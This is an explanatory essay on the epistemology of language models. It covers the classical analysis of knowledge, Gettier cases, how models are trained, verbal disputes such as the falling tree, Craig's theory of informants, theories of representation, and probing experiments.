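# Do Language Models Know Anything? Knowledge, Representation and Justified Belief

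## What is knowledge, and what is a language model?

A language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. When a user asks one of them for the capital of Mongolia, it correctly answers "Ulaanbaatar". Most people would casually say that the model knows the capital. Whether that is literally true is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. The answer depends on what knowing requires and on what happens inside the program.

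### Kinds of knowledge

The verb "know" covers several relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, introductory philosophy courses usually distinguish three. The first is knowing that something is the case, such as that Ithaca is in New York State. Philosophers call this propositional knowledge, because a proposition is what a declarative sentence states, and it is either true or false. The second is knowing how to do something, such as play the piano. The third is knowing someone or something by acquaintance, as people know their mothers, friends and pets.

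In 1912 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell defined acquaintance strictly, as direct awareness of a thing without any inference or any knowledge of truths about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* explains the contrast with the example of Jack the Ripper, whom people alive today can think of only through a description, as whoever committed certain murders in London in 1888. A language model that has processed only text about Mongolia also seems to lack acquaintance with the country. But so do most of the people who can name its capital, so this lack cannot settle whether the model knows what the capital is.

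Knowing how is harder to separate from knowing that. Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 1949 that they are distinct. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." The beginner now knows a true proposition about how to swim but may still be unable to swim. Ryle's opponents, who hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, often reply that the beginner has the right proposition but does not grasp it in the practical way that guides movement. If Ryle was right, a model's skill at translating or writing code does not settle whether it knows any facts. The question about Ulaanbaatar concerns propositional knowledge, because knowing what the capital of Mongolia is requires knowing that it is Ulaanbaatar.

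### The traditional analysis

Philosophers who analyse propositional knowledge look for conditions that every case of it meets and that nothing else meets. The best-known proposal has three. For a person S and a proposition P, S knows that P if and only if

1. P is true;
2. S believes that P; and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

A lucky guess shows what each condition is for. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a man named William tosses a coin and feels sure it will land tails, though he has nothing to go on. If it lands heads, he did not know that it would land tails, because it did not. In a second case, the coin lands tails, but William called "tails" only because the game required a call, and he had no opinion either way. His call was correct, but he still did not know, because he did not believe it. In a third case,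 he is confident and the coin lands tails, so he has a true belief, but only by luck. He lacks justification, the usual name for whatever makes a belief well founded.

In this analysis, a claim can be true even if nobody can check it. A coin that nobody looks at may still have landed heads. Belief means outright belief, which is closer to having settled a question than to thinking one answer fairly likely. Colin Radford challenged the belief condition in 1966 with the case of Albert, who thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but gets most of the answers right, including the year Queen Elizabeth I died (1603). Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some critics reply that Albert tacitly believes it, and others that he doesn't know it. The case is relevant to language models because their answers are often right, but their beliefs, if they have any, are hard to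 find.

A belief can be justified even if the believer has never argued for it. Most people know that five plus five equals ten, though they have never tried to justify it and would not know how to start. Philosophers disagree about whether the believer must have access to what supports the belief. Reliabilists hold that it is enough for the belief to come from a process that usually produces true beliefs.

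There may also be a weaker sense of "know" that needs no justification. John Hawthorne asks how many students in a class know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. A natural answer is the number who write "Vienna", whatever their reasons. In this sense, a model that answers "Ulaanbaatar" when asked for the capital of Mongolia could know the answer without justification, but it would still need to believe it. Most philosophers who accept the weak sense think there is also a stronger one, and that a theory of knowledge should explain the stronger one.

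The idea that knowledge is more than true belief goes back at least to Plato's *Theaetetus* (about 369 BC). Socrates describes a skilled lawyer who, in the short time a trial allows, persuades jurors of the truth about a robbery they did not see. He concludes that the jurors "have judged without knowledge", even if their verdict is correct (Perseids translation). The young mathematician Theaetetus then proposes that knowledge is true judgement with an account, which sounds much like justified true belief.

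*Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out three meanings of "account" that Socrates tests. If giving an account means only putting a thought into words, it is too easy. If it means listing a thing's elements, someone who can write the letters of "Theaetetus" in order has an account of the name, even without understanding how letters make syllables. If it means citing the mark that distinguishes a thing from everything else, the person must know that mark, so the definition of knowledge is circular. The dialogue ends without an answer. Plato's word, *epistēmē*, names something more stable and certain than everyday knowledge, so he was not trying to define quite the same thing as the modern formula does. Although that formula is called "traditional", philosophers through the ages did not generally accept it, and it was mainly its twentieth-century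 critics who spelled it out.

### Gettier's case

Gettier (1963), the most famous of those critics, argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that a belief can meet all three conditions without being knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumed that if someone justifiably believes P, correctly deduces Q from P and accepts Q for that reason, then their belief in Q is justified too.

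Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and by chance he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know this. His belief is true, and he has good evidence for it. But the belief is not knowledge, because the coins that make it true are his own, which he has never counted, and he based it on a count of Jones's.

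Philosophers now call examples of this kind Gettier cases, although they are much older than Gettier. Around 770 CE, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who mistakes a mirage for water and, on reaching the spot, happens to find water under a rock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records many attempts to repair the definition, some by making the third condition stricter and others by adding a fourth, but none has won general acceptance. Most philosophers still hold that each of the three conditions is necessary. If they are right, anything that fails one of the conditions does not know, though meeting all three may not be enough for knowledge.

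### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number called a weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. Large models have billions of weights. Training sets their values, and no programmer writes a rule about Mongolia into them.

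Software splits text into tokens from a fixed list before the network processes it. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, as Raschka explains in *Next-Token Prediction*. "Unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able", and a rare name such as "Ulaanbaatar" will probably take several tokens too. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers. An operation called attention then adjusts those numbers, layer by layer, according to the surrounding tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information from "class" to "it".

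At the end the network gives a probability to every token on its list, that is, a value for

P(next token | all the tokens so far).

*Introduction to Large Language Models*, a lecture by Jiang (2026) at Argonne National Laboratory, gives the example of a model continuing the text "The cat sat on the". The model assigns a probability of 0.41 to "mat", 0.19 to "floor" and 0.11 to "sofa". The program running the model picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It builds the whole answer this way, one token at a time.

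The first stage of training, pretraining, uses the same predictions. The network processes existing text, and at each position it receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.41 for the right token gives a penalty of about 0.89, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the next token is already in the text, and the process runs over trillions of tokens. Many sentences in that text name the capital of Mongolia, and weights that make "Ulaanbaatar" likely in such places result in a lower penalty.

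Predicting text well therefore requires the network to pick up many facts, or at least many patterns that match them. But the penalty measures how likely a text is, so it favors true statements only to the extent that the writers of the text were right. Jiang gives an example from her laboratory, where a user who wants a script for the supercomputer Aurora may get a fluent, confident one with commands for the wrong scheduling software. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, and they come from the same token-by-token process that produces correct answers.

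Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. In an example from the University of New Mexico, a base model and its further-trained version receive the same message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base model treats the message as text to continue, because nothing in its training marked it as one side of a conversation. It might well follow a question about Mongolia with more quiz questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample requests with good responses, then adjust it using people's rankings of its answers, so that helpful, honest and harmless answers become more likely.

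Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because its developers pretrained it to predict tokens. The inference is flawed because it leaves out post-training, and because the goal used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does. The training goal alone therefore cannot settle whether a model reasons or knows anything, and one has to examine the trained model.

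### What is in the weights and what is in the conversation

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. They contain whatever the model has retained from its training text, but not as a list of sentences that someone could look up. Models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. The training text stops at a certain date, so the weights contain no information about later events.

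Everything else that shapes an answer is in the context window, the stretch of tokens the network can process at once. Jiang puts the usual size in 2026 at about a million tokens. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies so far. If a user makes up a story in which Mongolia has moved its capital to Karakorum, the model will usually name Karakorum as the capital for the rest of that conversation. Its weights have not changed, so in a new conversation it will name Ulaanbaatar again.

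Leading models can write out reasoning before they answer. This text becomes part of the context and affects the answer, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Many models can also call tools such as a search engine, which adds documents to the context without changing the weights. So a model can produce the answer "Ulaanbaatar" from its weights or copy it from a web page it has just retrieved.

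### The capital of Mongolia

AI researchers often say that models know facts. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, trace one common standard to a 2019 paper by Petroni and colleagues. By this standard, a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence like "The capital of Germany is __". Fierro and colleagues object that a model may put "Berlin" there and "Hamburg" in a reworded version of the sentence. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, asks what, if anything, a model knows when people assume it knows that Paris is the capital of France.

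In the Mongolian case the truth condition is met, because Ulaanbaatar is the capital. The rest is open:

- Does anything inside the model represent Mongolia, the country, or does the network only track which words tend to appear near the word "Mongolia"?
- Does the model believe that Ulaanbaatar is the capital, or does it merely produce the sentence? If there is a belief, does it belong to the network or to the helpful character whose lines the network writes?
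- Does the model have grounds for the answer? Much of its training text came from people who did know the capital, but a pupil who learns it from an atlas can say where the information came from and why an atlas deserves trust.
- Does the model need to feel anything? Some philosophers think that nothing without qualia, the felt qualities of experience, could know or believe at all.
- Would two people who agreed on every detail of how the model works still have something to disagree about, or only a choice of how to use the word "know"?

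## Is the question only about words, like the falling tree?

The argument over whether a language model knows the capital of Mongolia resembles the old puzzle of whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in a forest where nobody can hear it. Many people think the puzzle is only about the word "sound". If the argument about language models is only about the word "know", the two sides could settle it by agreeing on a definition.

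### Where the puzzle comes from

George Berkeley, the Irish philosopher and bishop often credited with the puzzle, never posed it, though he did write about trees that nobody perceives. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he argued that tables, trees, sounds and everything else the senses detect exist only in minds that perceive them. To say there was a sound, he wrote, is to say that "it was heard". He imagined a reader objecting that it is easy to picture trees in a park with nobody there. He replied that this reader is thinking of the trees all the while, and so has not conceived of trees outside every mind. He allowed that the trees in a garden may still exist after people leave, because some other spirit may perceive them.

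The question about the falling tree appeared in American newspapers and magazines in the nineteenth century. *If a tree falls* (Zimmer, 2005), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quotes a reader of *The Chautauquan* who asked in June 1883 about a tree falling on an island without people. The editors answered that there would be no sound, because sound is a sensation in the ear. In April 1884 the editors of *Scientific American* gave much the same answer, "If there be no ears to hear, there will be no sound." In July 1905 they said that there would be a sound, because sound consists of waves in the air. The earliest text Zimmer quotes that links the question to Berkeley is a *Washington Post* column from 1935.

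Members of the list later found older examples. Lighter (2020), in *If a tree falls*, quotes a Vermont newspaper of June 1853 on a village debating society that was about to discuss the question "If a tree falls, and no one hears it, does it make a noise?", with three speakers on each side. O'Toole (2020), in *If a tree falls*, reports a printing from May 1853 and adds a journalist's remark from 1849 that philosophers suppose summer lightning makes thunder "though no one hears it". A Nevada journalist, also quoted in that discussion, wrote in 1876 that the question looks simple but "admits of a variety of argument".

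### Two meanings of "sound"

The usual answer, as in OUPblog's *If a tree falls in the forest*, is that "sound" has two meanings. It can mean the pressure waves the falling tree sends through the air, or the experience someone has when such waves reach the ear. The empty forest contains the waves but not the experience. The editors of *Scientific American* used one meaning in 1884 and the other in 1905, so they did not contradict themselves about any fact.

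Some philosophers of perception would find this too quick, because they disagree about what people hear. Some think it is the wave, while others think it is the crash at the tree that sets the air moving, since listeners hear sounds as coming from particular places. Berkeley raised a related difficulty in his *Three Dialogues* of 1713, where one character argues that if a real sound is a motion of the air, people might see or feel it but could never hear it. But most people who argue about the tree have no such theory in mind.

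Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, uses the puzzle to illustrate how arguments over definitions go wrong. In *Disputing Definitions*, on the site Read the Sequences, he invents a quarrel between Albert, who insists that the crash sends vibrations through the ground and the air, and Barry, who says that nobody hears anything. They trade insults, then consult a dictionary, which lists both meanings. They agree on almost everything that happens in the forest, but they don't feel that they agree. Yudkowsky then imagines a time traveller asking them, just before the quarrel, how people should define "sound". Neither cares, and Barry suggests tossing a coin.

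Yudkowsky recommends that both sides describe the event in plainer terms, such as vibrations and experiences, or coin a new word for each meaning. Barry can then say that the tree makes an "alberzle" but not a "bargulum", and Albert has nothing to object to. Yudkowsky thinks this ends many, but not all, disputes about how to classify things.

A companion essay, *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, tries to explain why a question can seem to remain even when everyone has all the facts. It describes a factory where a worker sorts blue eggs, called bleggs, from red cubes, called rubes. Bleggs usually contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium, but about 2% of the blue eggs contain palladium instead. If the worker is deciding which bin one of these eggs belongs in, she should treat it as a rube, but if she wants to know whether it will glow in the dark, she should treat it as a blegg, because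 nearly all blue eggs glow. Once she has checked its colour, shape, metal and glow, she has nothing left to find out, yet she may still wonder whether it is really a blegg.

Yudkowsky explains this by comparing two simple neural networks. In one, every unit stands for a property the worker can check, and each unit connects to all the others. In the other, which is faster and uses less computation, each property connects only to a central unit for the category "blegg". After the worker has checked every property, the central unit can still be on or off. If human brains work somewhat like the second network, he argues, people will experience the unsettled central unit as an unanswered question about the egg. He thinks the same happened when people who knew Pluto's orbit, shape and mass went on asking whether it was a planet.

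This is a hypothesis about psychology, and Yudkowsky reports no experiment to support it. Even if he is right, it shows only that people can feel that a question is open when none is. They need some other test to find out whether one is open in a particular case.

### Banning the word

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, offers such a test. His paper *Verbal Disputes* (2011) begins with an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, always keeping the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel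 move. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when an apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from a disagreement about what an expression means.

The test has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, and that forms part of their original dispute. Roughly, if they came to agree on this sentence, they would agree on the original one too.
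3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it probably was.

If two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet give up the word "planet", they will struggle to find anything else about Pluto to disagree on. People arguing about whether a defendant is a murderer, however, may still disagree about whether he used the knife after they give up the word "murderer". Many disputes are partly verbal, in that the parties use a word differently and also disagree about a fact.

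Whether banning the word "sound" ends the dispute depends on who is arguing. Albert and Barry have nothing left to disagree about once they stop using it. But Berkeley and a modern physicist would still disagree about whether air can vibrate when no mind perceives it, because Berkeley held that motion, too, exists only in minds that perceive it.

Chalmers allows one exception. Some words may be so basic that nobody can restate a disagreement about them in simpler terms. He calls these disagreements bedrock disputes, and thinks "ought" and "conscious" probably give rise to them. Banning the word in a bedrock dispute leaves people unable to express a disagreement that is still real.

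The answer matters because people should declare a dispute over if it is merely verbal, as Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* cautions that philosophers usually state their views with care, so anyone who accuses them of merely arguing about words has a heavy burden of proof.

### Three things "knows" could mean

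The comparison between the tree and a language model can now be made exact. Suppose Ana says that the model knows that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and Ben says that it does not. If they give up the word "know", they can still discuss these sentences:

- (a) The model stores and uses the information that Ulaanbaatar is the capital.
- (b) The model has a justified true belief that Ulaanbaatar is the capital.
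- (c) The model consciously grasps that Ulaanbaatar is the capital.

Gettier cases suggest that (b) does not mean exactly the same as "the model knows", but the test only needs a sentence that captures part of the disagreement.

Ana may have meant (a) and Ben (c), and both may accept (a) and reject (c). If so, they are in the same position as Albert and Barry. In people, storing a fact, believing it for good reasons and consciously grasping it usually occur together, as vibrations and hearing do. A language model may have the first without the others, just as the empty forest has vibrations without hearing. If Ana and Ben agree on all three sentences and everything else about the model, they have only the word "know" left to argue about, even if they still feel that they have not settled whether the model *really* knows. Chalmers says it would be "fetishistic" to value an answer to such a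 leftover question for its own sake.

Other pairs will still disagree after the ban. On (a), few people who understand the technology would deny that something in the model's weights produces the name, but they may disagree about how widely the model uses the information. For example, they may disagree about whether it answers "Mongolia" when someone asks which country has Ulaanbaatar as its capital, or points out the mistake in a travel plan that sends a diplomat to the Mongolian government in Karakorum. A model whose answer changes when someone rewords the question uses its information poorly. Ana and Ben can run tests like these, and the results do not depend on what either of them means by "know". They may also disagree about another fact about the model, whether anything in the network represents Mongolia.

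With (b), nobody disputes that the answer is true, but "justified" and "belief" are as contentious as "know", so Ana and Ben can ban them too. Chalmers does this with "justified", which reliabilists and their opponents apply by different standards. Suppose the model gives the right capital for 99 countries in every 100, but has no access to the evidence for its answers. Ana and Ben can then agree that its answer about Mongolia meets the reliabilists' standard and fails their opponents'. If they go on arguing about which standard is the real one, they may be arguing about a word. They may also have a real disagreement about something further, such as what a thinker ought to believe.

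Chalmers proposes a similar treatment of "belief". He would list the roles that people expect a belief to play and ask which states play them, instead of asking what belief is. One state in a model might only produce the word "Ulaanbaatar" in reply to a question. Another might also shape the model's travel advice and persist when a user insists on a different city. Which of these states a given model has is a question of fact. Once that is settled, any disagreement over which to call a "belief" is, on this view, mostly about words. Some philosophers would resist this because they think the concept of knowledge is basic, so no list of simpler facts can replace the question of whether the model knows.

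The third sentence is the hardest to restate. If Ana accepts (c) and Ben rejects it, they can ban "consciously" and ask whether there is something it is like to be the model, but that is only another way of asking whether the model is conscious. Chalmers describes the same difficulty with two people who agree on everything else about a mouse but disagree about whether it has experiences. He thinks their disagreement would be real. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that once people know how a creature tells things apart, reports on them and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. So philosophers disagree even about whether a dispute over (c) would be verbal. They also disagree about whether grasping a fact has to be conscious.

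People can also disagree because they set different standards for knowledge. Chalmers mentions a view on which "know" sometimes refers to an undemanding kind of knowledge, which people often have, and sometimes to a demanding kind, which nobody has. If Ben denies that the model knows the capital because it could conceivably be wrong, he should also deny that Ana knows it, so his objection would not be specific to language models.

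### How far the comparison holds

Albert and Barry share a complete account of what happens in the forest, but nobody has one for what happens inside a large language model. The falling tree would be a closer analogy if nobody knew whether the forest had any air, because people would then have a factual question to settle as well as a definition to choose.

The related debate about whether language models understand text also mixes a question about words with a question about facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers as "deeply divided" over it. Models can often infer that a colleague praised only for punctuality may not be highly regarded. Sceptics reply with the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese will find each symbol explained by more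 symbols, and never reach anything outside the language. The disagreement is probably partly about the word "understand", since one side can define it by what a model does and the other by the model's connection to the world. But *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, on some accounts, a model may fail to understand because it lacks satisfactory internal representations of the world, and choosing a definition can't settle whether it lacks them.

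The dispute about knowledge is therefore at most partly about words. Two people who accept the same evidence about a model may disagree only about what "know" means, but the evidence is still incomplete, and many in the debate disagree about what it shows.

### What the word "know" is for

A purely verbal question can still matter. Chalmers gives the example of "torture". People can distinguish several senses of the word, but whether a community applies it to an act may greatly affect how people treat that act. According to an influential theory of why people have the concept of knowledge, whether people apply the word "know" has consequences too.

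Craig (1990), in *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, set aside the search for a definition and asked what need the concept serves. As Kusch and McKenna, in *The Genealogical Method in Epistemology*, explain, he imagined a small, cooperative community whose members depend on one another for information. Someone at the top of a tree can see whether a tiger is approaching the village, and those on the ground cannot. They need a way to pick out good informants. Craig's hypothesis is that the concept of knowledge grew from that need. In a typical case, a good informant on some question

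- is as likely to be right as the person asking needs;
- is honest;
- can get the person asking to believe the answer;
- is within reach;
- is understandable; and
- has some sign by which others can recognise a good informant, such as being up the tree.

Craig offered these features as a description of typical cases, not as a new definition, and people may use the concept when some of them are missing. The early concept depends on the needs of whoever is asking. It becomes more general, he argued, when people start to recommend informants to others. A recommended informant must satisfy people with different needs, including very demanding people who will not rely on someone who is right by luck. This would explain why a lucky guess does not count as knowledge. Craig thought that people everywhere still face situations of this kind, and he did not mean the story as history.

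Language models have some of these features. A model is available at any hour, answers in plain language and is usually right about capital cities. The last feature is more of a problem. Among people, a fluent and detailed answer is often a sign that the speaker knows the subject. A model can be just as fluent when it is wrong, so someone who judges it by fluency and detail may trust it too much.

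Craig also distinguished informants, who tell people things, from sources of information, such as the rings from which people read a tree's age. Whether a language model is more like the person in the tree or the rings depends partly on whether it can tell people things or only produces text from which they learn. Consciousness is not among the features of a good informant, but this is weak evidence that knowing does not require it, because the people in Craig's story are choosing among other people and have no reason to ask whether an informant is conscious.

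If "knows" marks an informant as trustworthy, the choice between (a), (b) and (c) has practical effects. A company that says its model knows medicine may mean only (a), while patients take it as a reason to trust the model as they would a doctor. A critic who says the model knows nothing may be thinking of (c), while users conclude that its answers are usually wrong. Both could avoid the confusion by stating how often the model is right on the subject. So it is reasonable to argue about how people ought to use "know" and whether they should redefine it for machines. Chalmers treats the argument over Pluto in this way, as a question about which use of "planet" would best serve science and the wider culture.

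Some philosophers who disagree with Craig think that "know" mainly signals that people can stop inquiring, and others think that it serves to reassure a listener. Kusch and McKenna reply that one concept can have several functions. The rival theories raise much the same worry about language models as Craig's does. A user who hears that the model knows the answer may stop checking, whether she takes "knows" as a recommendation or as a signal that the inquiry is over.

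### Knowing about what nobody observes

The tree puzzle can also be read as a question about knowledge rather than words. Someone who understands that "sound" can mean vibrations may still ask how anyone could know that an unobserved tree makes any. Berkeley, who raised this kind of question, argued that people learn from their senses only about their own sensations. They cannot use reason to infer from those sensations that objects exist outside the mind, because dreams show that people can have such sensations with no object present. A mind that had exactly the same sensations, but no physical world around it, would have just as much reason to believe in one.

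Most people are less demanding and infer that the unheard tree behaves like the trees they have heard, or they leave a microphone in the forest. But part of Berkeley's argument carries over to language models, because a user sees only the model's text. A network with an internal state that is about Mongolia and a network that merely associates words could both answer "Ulaanbaatar". If all their other answers matched too, the user would have the same evidence about each. The two networks would be equally likely to fail her quiz questions, but (a) might be true of one in a fuller sense than of the other.

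Unlike the user, researchers can record the numbers inside a network while it produces an answer, change them, and see whether the answer changes. These experiments work rather like the microphone in the forest, and they give direct evidence about (a) and some parts of (b). There is no instrument for (c) that all sides would accept, because they disagree about which physical or computational signs, if any, would show that a model is conscious.

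## What makes an internal state represent something?

Researchers who record a language model's internal activity get long lists of numbers. Before they can conclude that some of those numbers are about Mongolia, for example, they need an account of how one thing can be about another. Philosophers call what a representation conveys about the world its content. They have several theories of where content comes from, most of them developed for people and animals before today's language models existed.

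### The frog and the bee

A frog flicks out its tongue when a fly passes. Suppose a particular state of its nervous system triggers the flick. Flies usually cause this state, but bees sometimes do too. Most people would say the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a bee. Millière and Buckner use this example to show what a theory of content has to explain.

The simplest theory, that a state is about whatever causes it, leaves no room for error. If flies and bees both cause the same state in a frog, then on this theory the state means "fly or bee", and the frog is right every time. A state that can never be wrong is only an effect, like a footprint, and does not represent anything. Knowledge requires a true belief, and only a state that can be right or wrong can be true.

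The American philosopher Fred Dretske started from information, which he defined in terms of probability. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that on his definition a state carries the information that p if, given certain background conditions,

P(p | the state occurs) = 1.

Smoke carries the information that there is a fire if, in the given conditions, there is never smoke without fire. Since nothing can carry false information in this sense, the definition alone does not explain the frog's mistake. Dretske therefore added that a state represents whatever it carried information about when the animal finished learning to use it. A bee that triggers the state later can then cause a mistake. But it is hard to say when learning ends, and if a bee triggered the state at that stage, the state would still represent "fly or bee".

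Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, looked at how a state's causes depend on one another for their effect. A cleverly painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras do. Zebras would still have this effect if painted mules did not, so Fodor concluded that the thought is about zebras. By the same reasoning, the frog's state is about flies if bees trigger it only because flies do. But someone could reply that flies and bees both trigger it only because they are small, dark and moving, in which case the state is about small, dark, moving things.

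Ruth Millikan appealed to evolutionary history. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it helped animals survive. In the same way, the function of the frog's state is whatever that state did in the frog's ancestors that helped them survive. It made them snap at small moving things, and this helped because those things were usually food. If a frog snaps at a bee and the bee is no good as food, the state has failed to do what natural selection preserved it for.

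Philosophers who accept this approach still disagree about what a given state represents. Karen Neander argued that the corresponding state in toads represents small, dark, moving objects, because toads that responded to such objects caught more flies. A bee is small, dark and moving, so on her theory a toad that snaps at one has represented it correctly, even though the bee is bad to eat. On Millikan's theory the content is closer to "food", so the toad has misrepresented the bee. A similar disagreement arises over language models. A state that helps a model produce "Ulaanbaatar" might represent the city, or only the texts in which people mention it.

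Other theories start from the relations among representations. On these theories, a map represents a region because the distances between its marks match the distances between the towns. But such matches are easy to find, and the same marks might fit the towns of another country equally well. The philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore requires that the system exploit the match, so that its success at some task depends on it. For example, a walker exploits the match when he reaches a town because the map's distances are right.

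The American philosopher Ned Block developed the idea that a concept's content comes from its role in thought. On this view, a thought is about bachelors partly because the thinker will infer "unmarried" from it. Words such as "and" are the easiest case, because their meaning is little more than the inferences they allow. Block's version also included in a concept's role the links from the senses to thought and from thought to action.

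### Information, use and function

Millière and Buckner find that theories which explain content in terms of natural facts, such as causes and history, largely agree on two conditions:

- **Information.** The state reliably carries information about the thing it represents.
- **Use.** That information guides what the system does next, so that altering the state would change the system's behaviour in a way that fits its content.

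A state must do more than carry information to represent something, because every effect carries some information about its cause. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree does nothing with it. Requiring that the system use the information excludes the rings, but the two conditions together still do not explain error. The frog's state carries the information that a fly or a bee is nearby, and the frog uses it to snap at both, so neither condition makes the state wrong when a bee causes it.

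This is why most such theories add a function, which determines what the state is supposed to carry information about. Evolution or learning can supply the function, and for some machines the designers' intentions may supply it. An error can then arise when the wrong thing triggers the state, as the bee does, or when the system uses a correct state wrongly. Buckner has proposed a forward-looking alternative, in which a state is about whatever the system's own way of correcting errors would make it track better over time.

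### A worked example: singular and plural

Millière and Buckner show how researchers can test these conditions in a language model. Take the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are", because the subject is "keys". A model that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". To find out whether a model that chooses correctly represents the subject as plural, researchers can proceed in three steps:

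1. **Probe.** They run many sentences through the model, record its activity at one layer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from that activity whether the subject is singular or plural. They then try the probe on new sentences. If it is nearly always right, the activity carries the information.
2. **Intervention.** They remove the information about number from the activity and leave the rest as it was. If the model now continues with "is", it had been using that information.
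3. **Correction.** They find a sentence that the model gets wrong, such as "The key to the cabinets", continued with "are". If the probe reads the activity as plural, they shift it to a value that the probe reads as singular. If the model then produces "is", they have evidence that it went wrong because it had represented the subject as plural.

A probe alone doesn't show that a model represents something, because the activity may contain information that the model never uses. A powerful probe may also compute the answer from other information in the activity. Researchers can address both problems by changing the activity and checking whether the model's output changes as expected. Lasri and colleagues found in 2022 that erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to subjects. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a similar test with the words "I ate these".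 If researchers change the state for "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was using that state.

The correction step can also show that an error has a different source. If the probe classifies the subject as singular and the model still writes "are", the network probably represented the subject's number correctly and then misused it.

None of these steps shows that the state is *supposed* to track the subject's number, and a wrong value is an error only if it is. Showing that requires a theory of function, and in this case selection during training gives a plausible one. A model that tracks the subject's number predicts verbs better, so training favours weights that produce states that track it.

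### Can text alone supply content?

Grammatical number is a feature of the text that the network processes, but a model trained only on text has had no contact with the country of Mongolia except through words. Some philosophers and linguists conclude that nothing in such a model could be about Mongolia, and that its answers have meaning only because people read meaning into them.

The American philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. He imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, identifying the symbols only by their shapes, and passes out other symbols that are excellent answers. He does this without understanding Chinese, and he argued that a computer running the same program would not understand it either, because the computer has nothing that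 he lacks.

Many critics have replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not know what any of the symbols meant. Others suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera. Searle thought the camera would only supply more symbols. But his argument is mainly about understanding, and a system might contain states that are about things without understanding anything, as the frog may well do.

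Harnad's grounding problem, with its dictionary written only in Chinese, is more directly about content. He asked how symbols that a machine handles only by their shape could mean anything to the machine itself. His solution was to tie some of the symbols to the senses through internal states that preserve the shapes of things and others that sort things into kinds. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this only ties one kind of representation to another and leaves open how the sensory states come to be about the world.

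In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but over time it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. It can produce the signal for "coconut" wherever an English speaker would, yet it has never come across a coconut. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and they argue that nobody could learn that relation from the form of the words alone.

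Bender and Koller expected the octopus in their thought experiment to be exposed when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they suppose that the islanders never notice the octopus has taken the place of one of them. This removes the prediction from the thought experiment and leaves only the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing.

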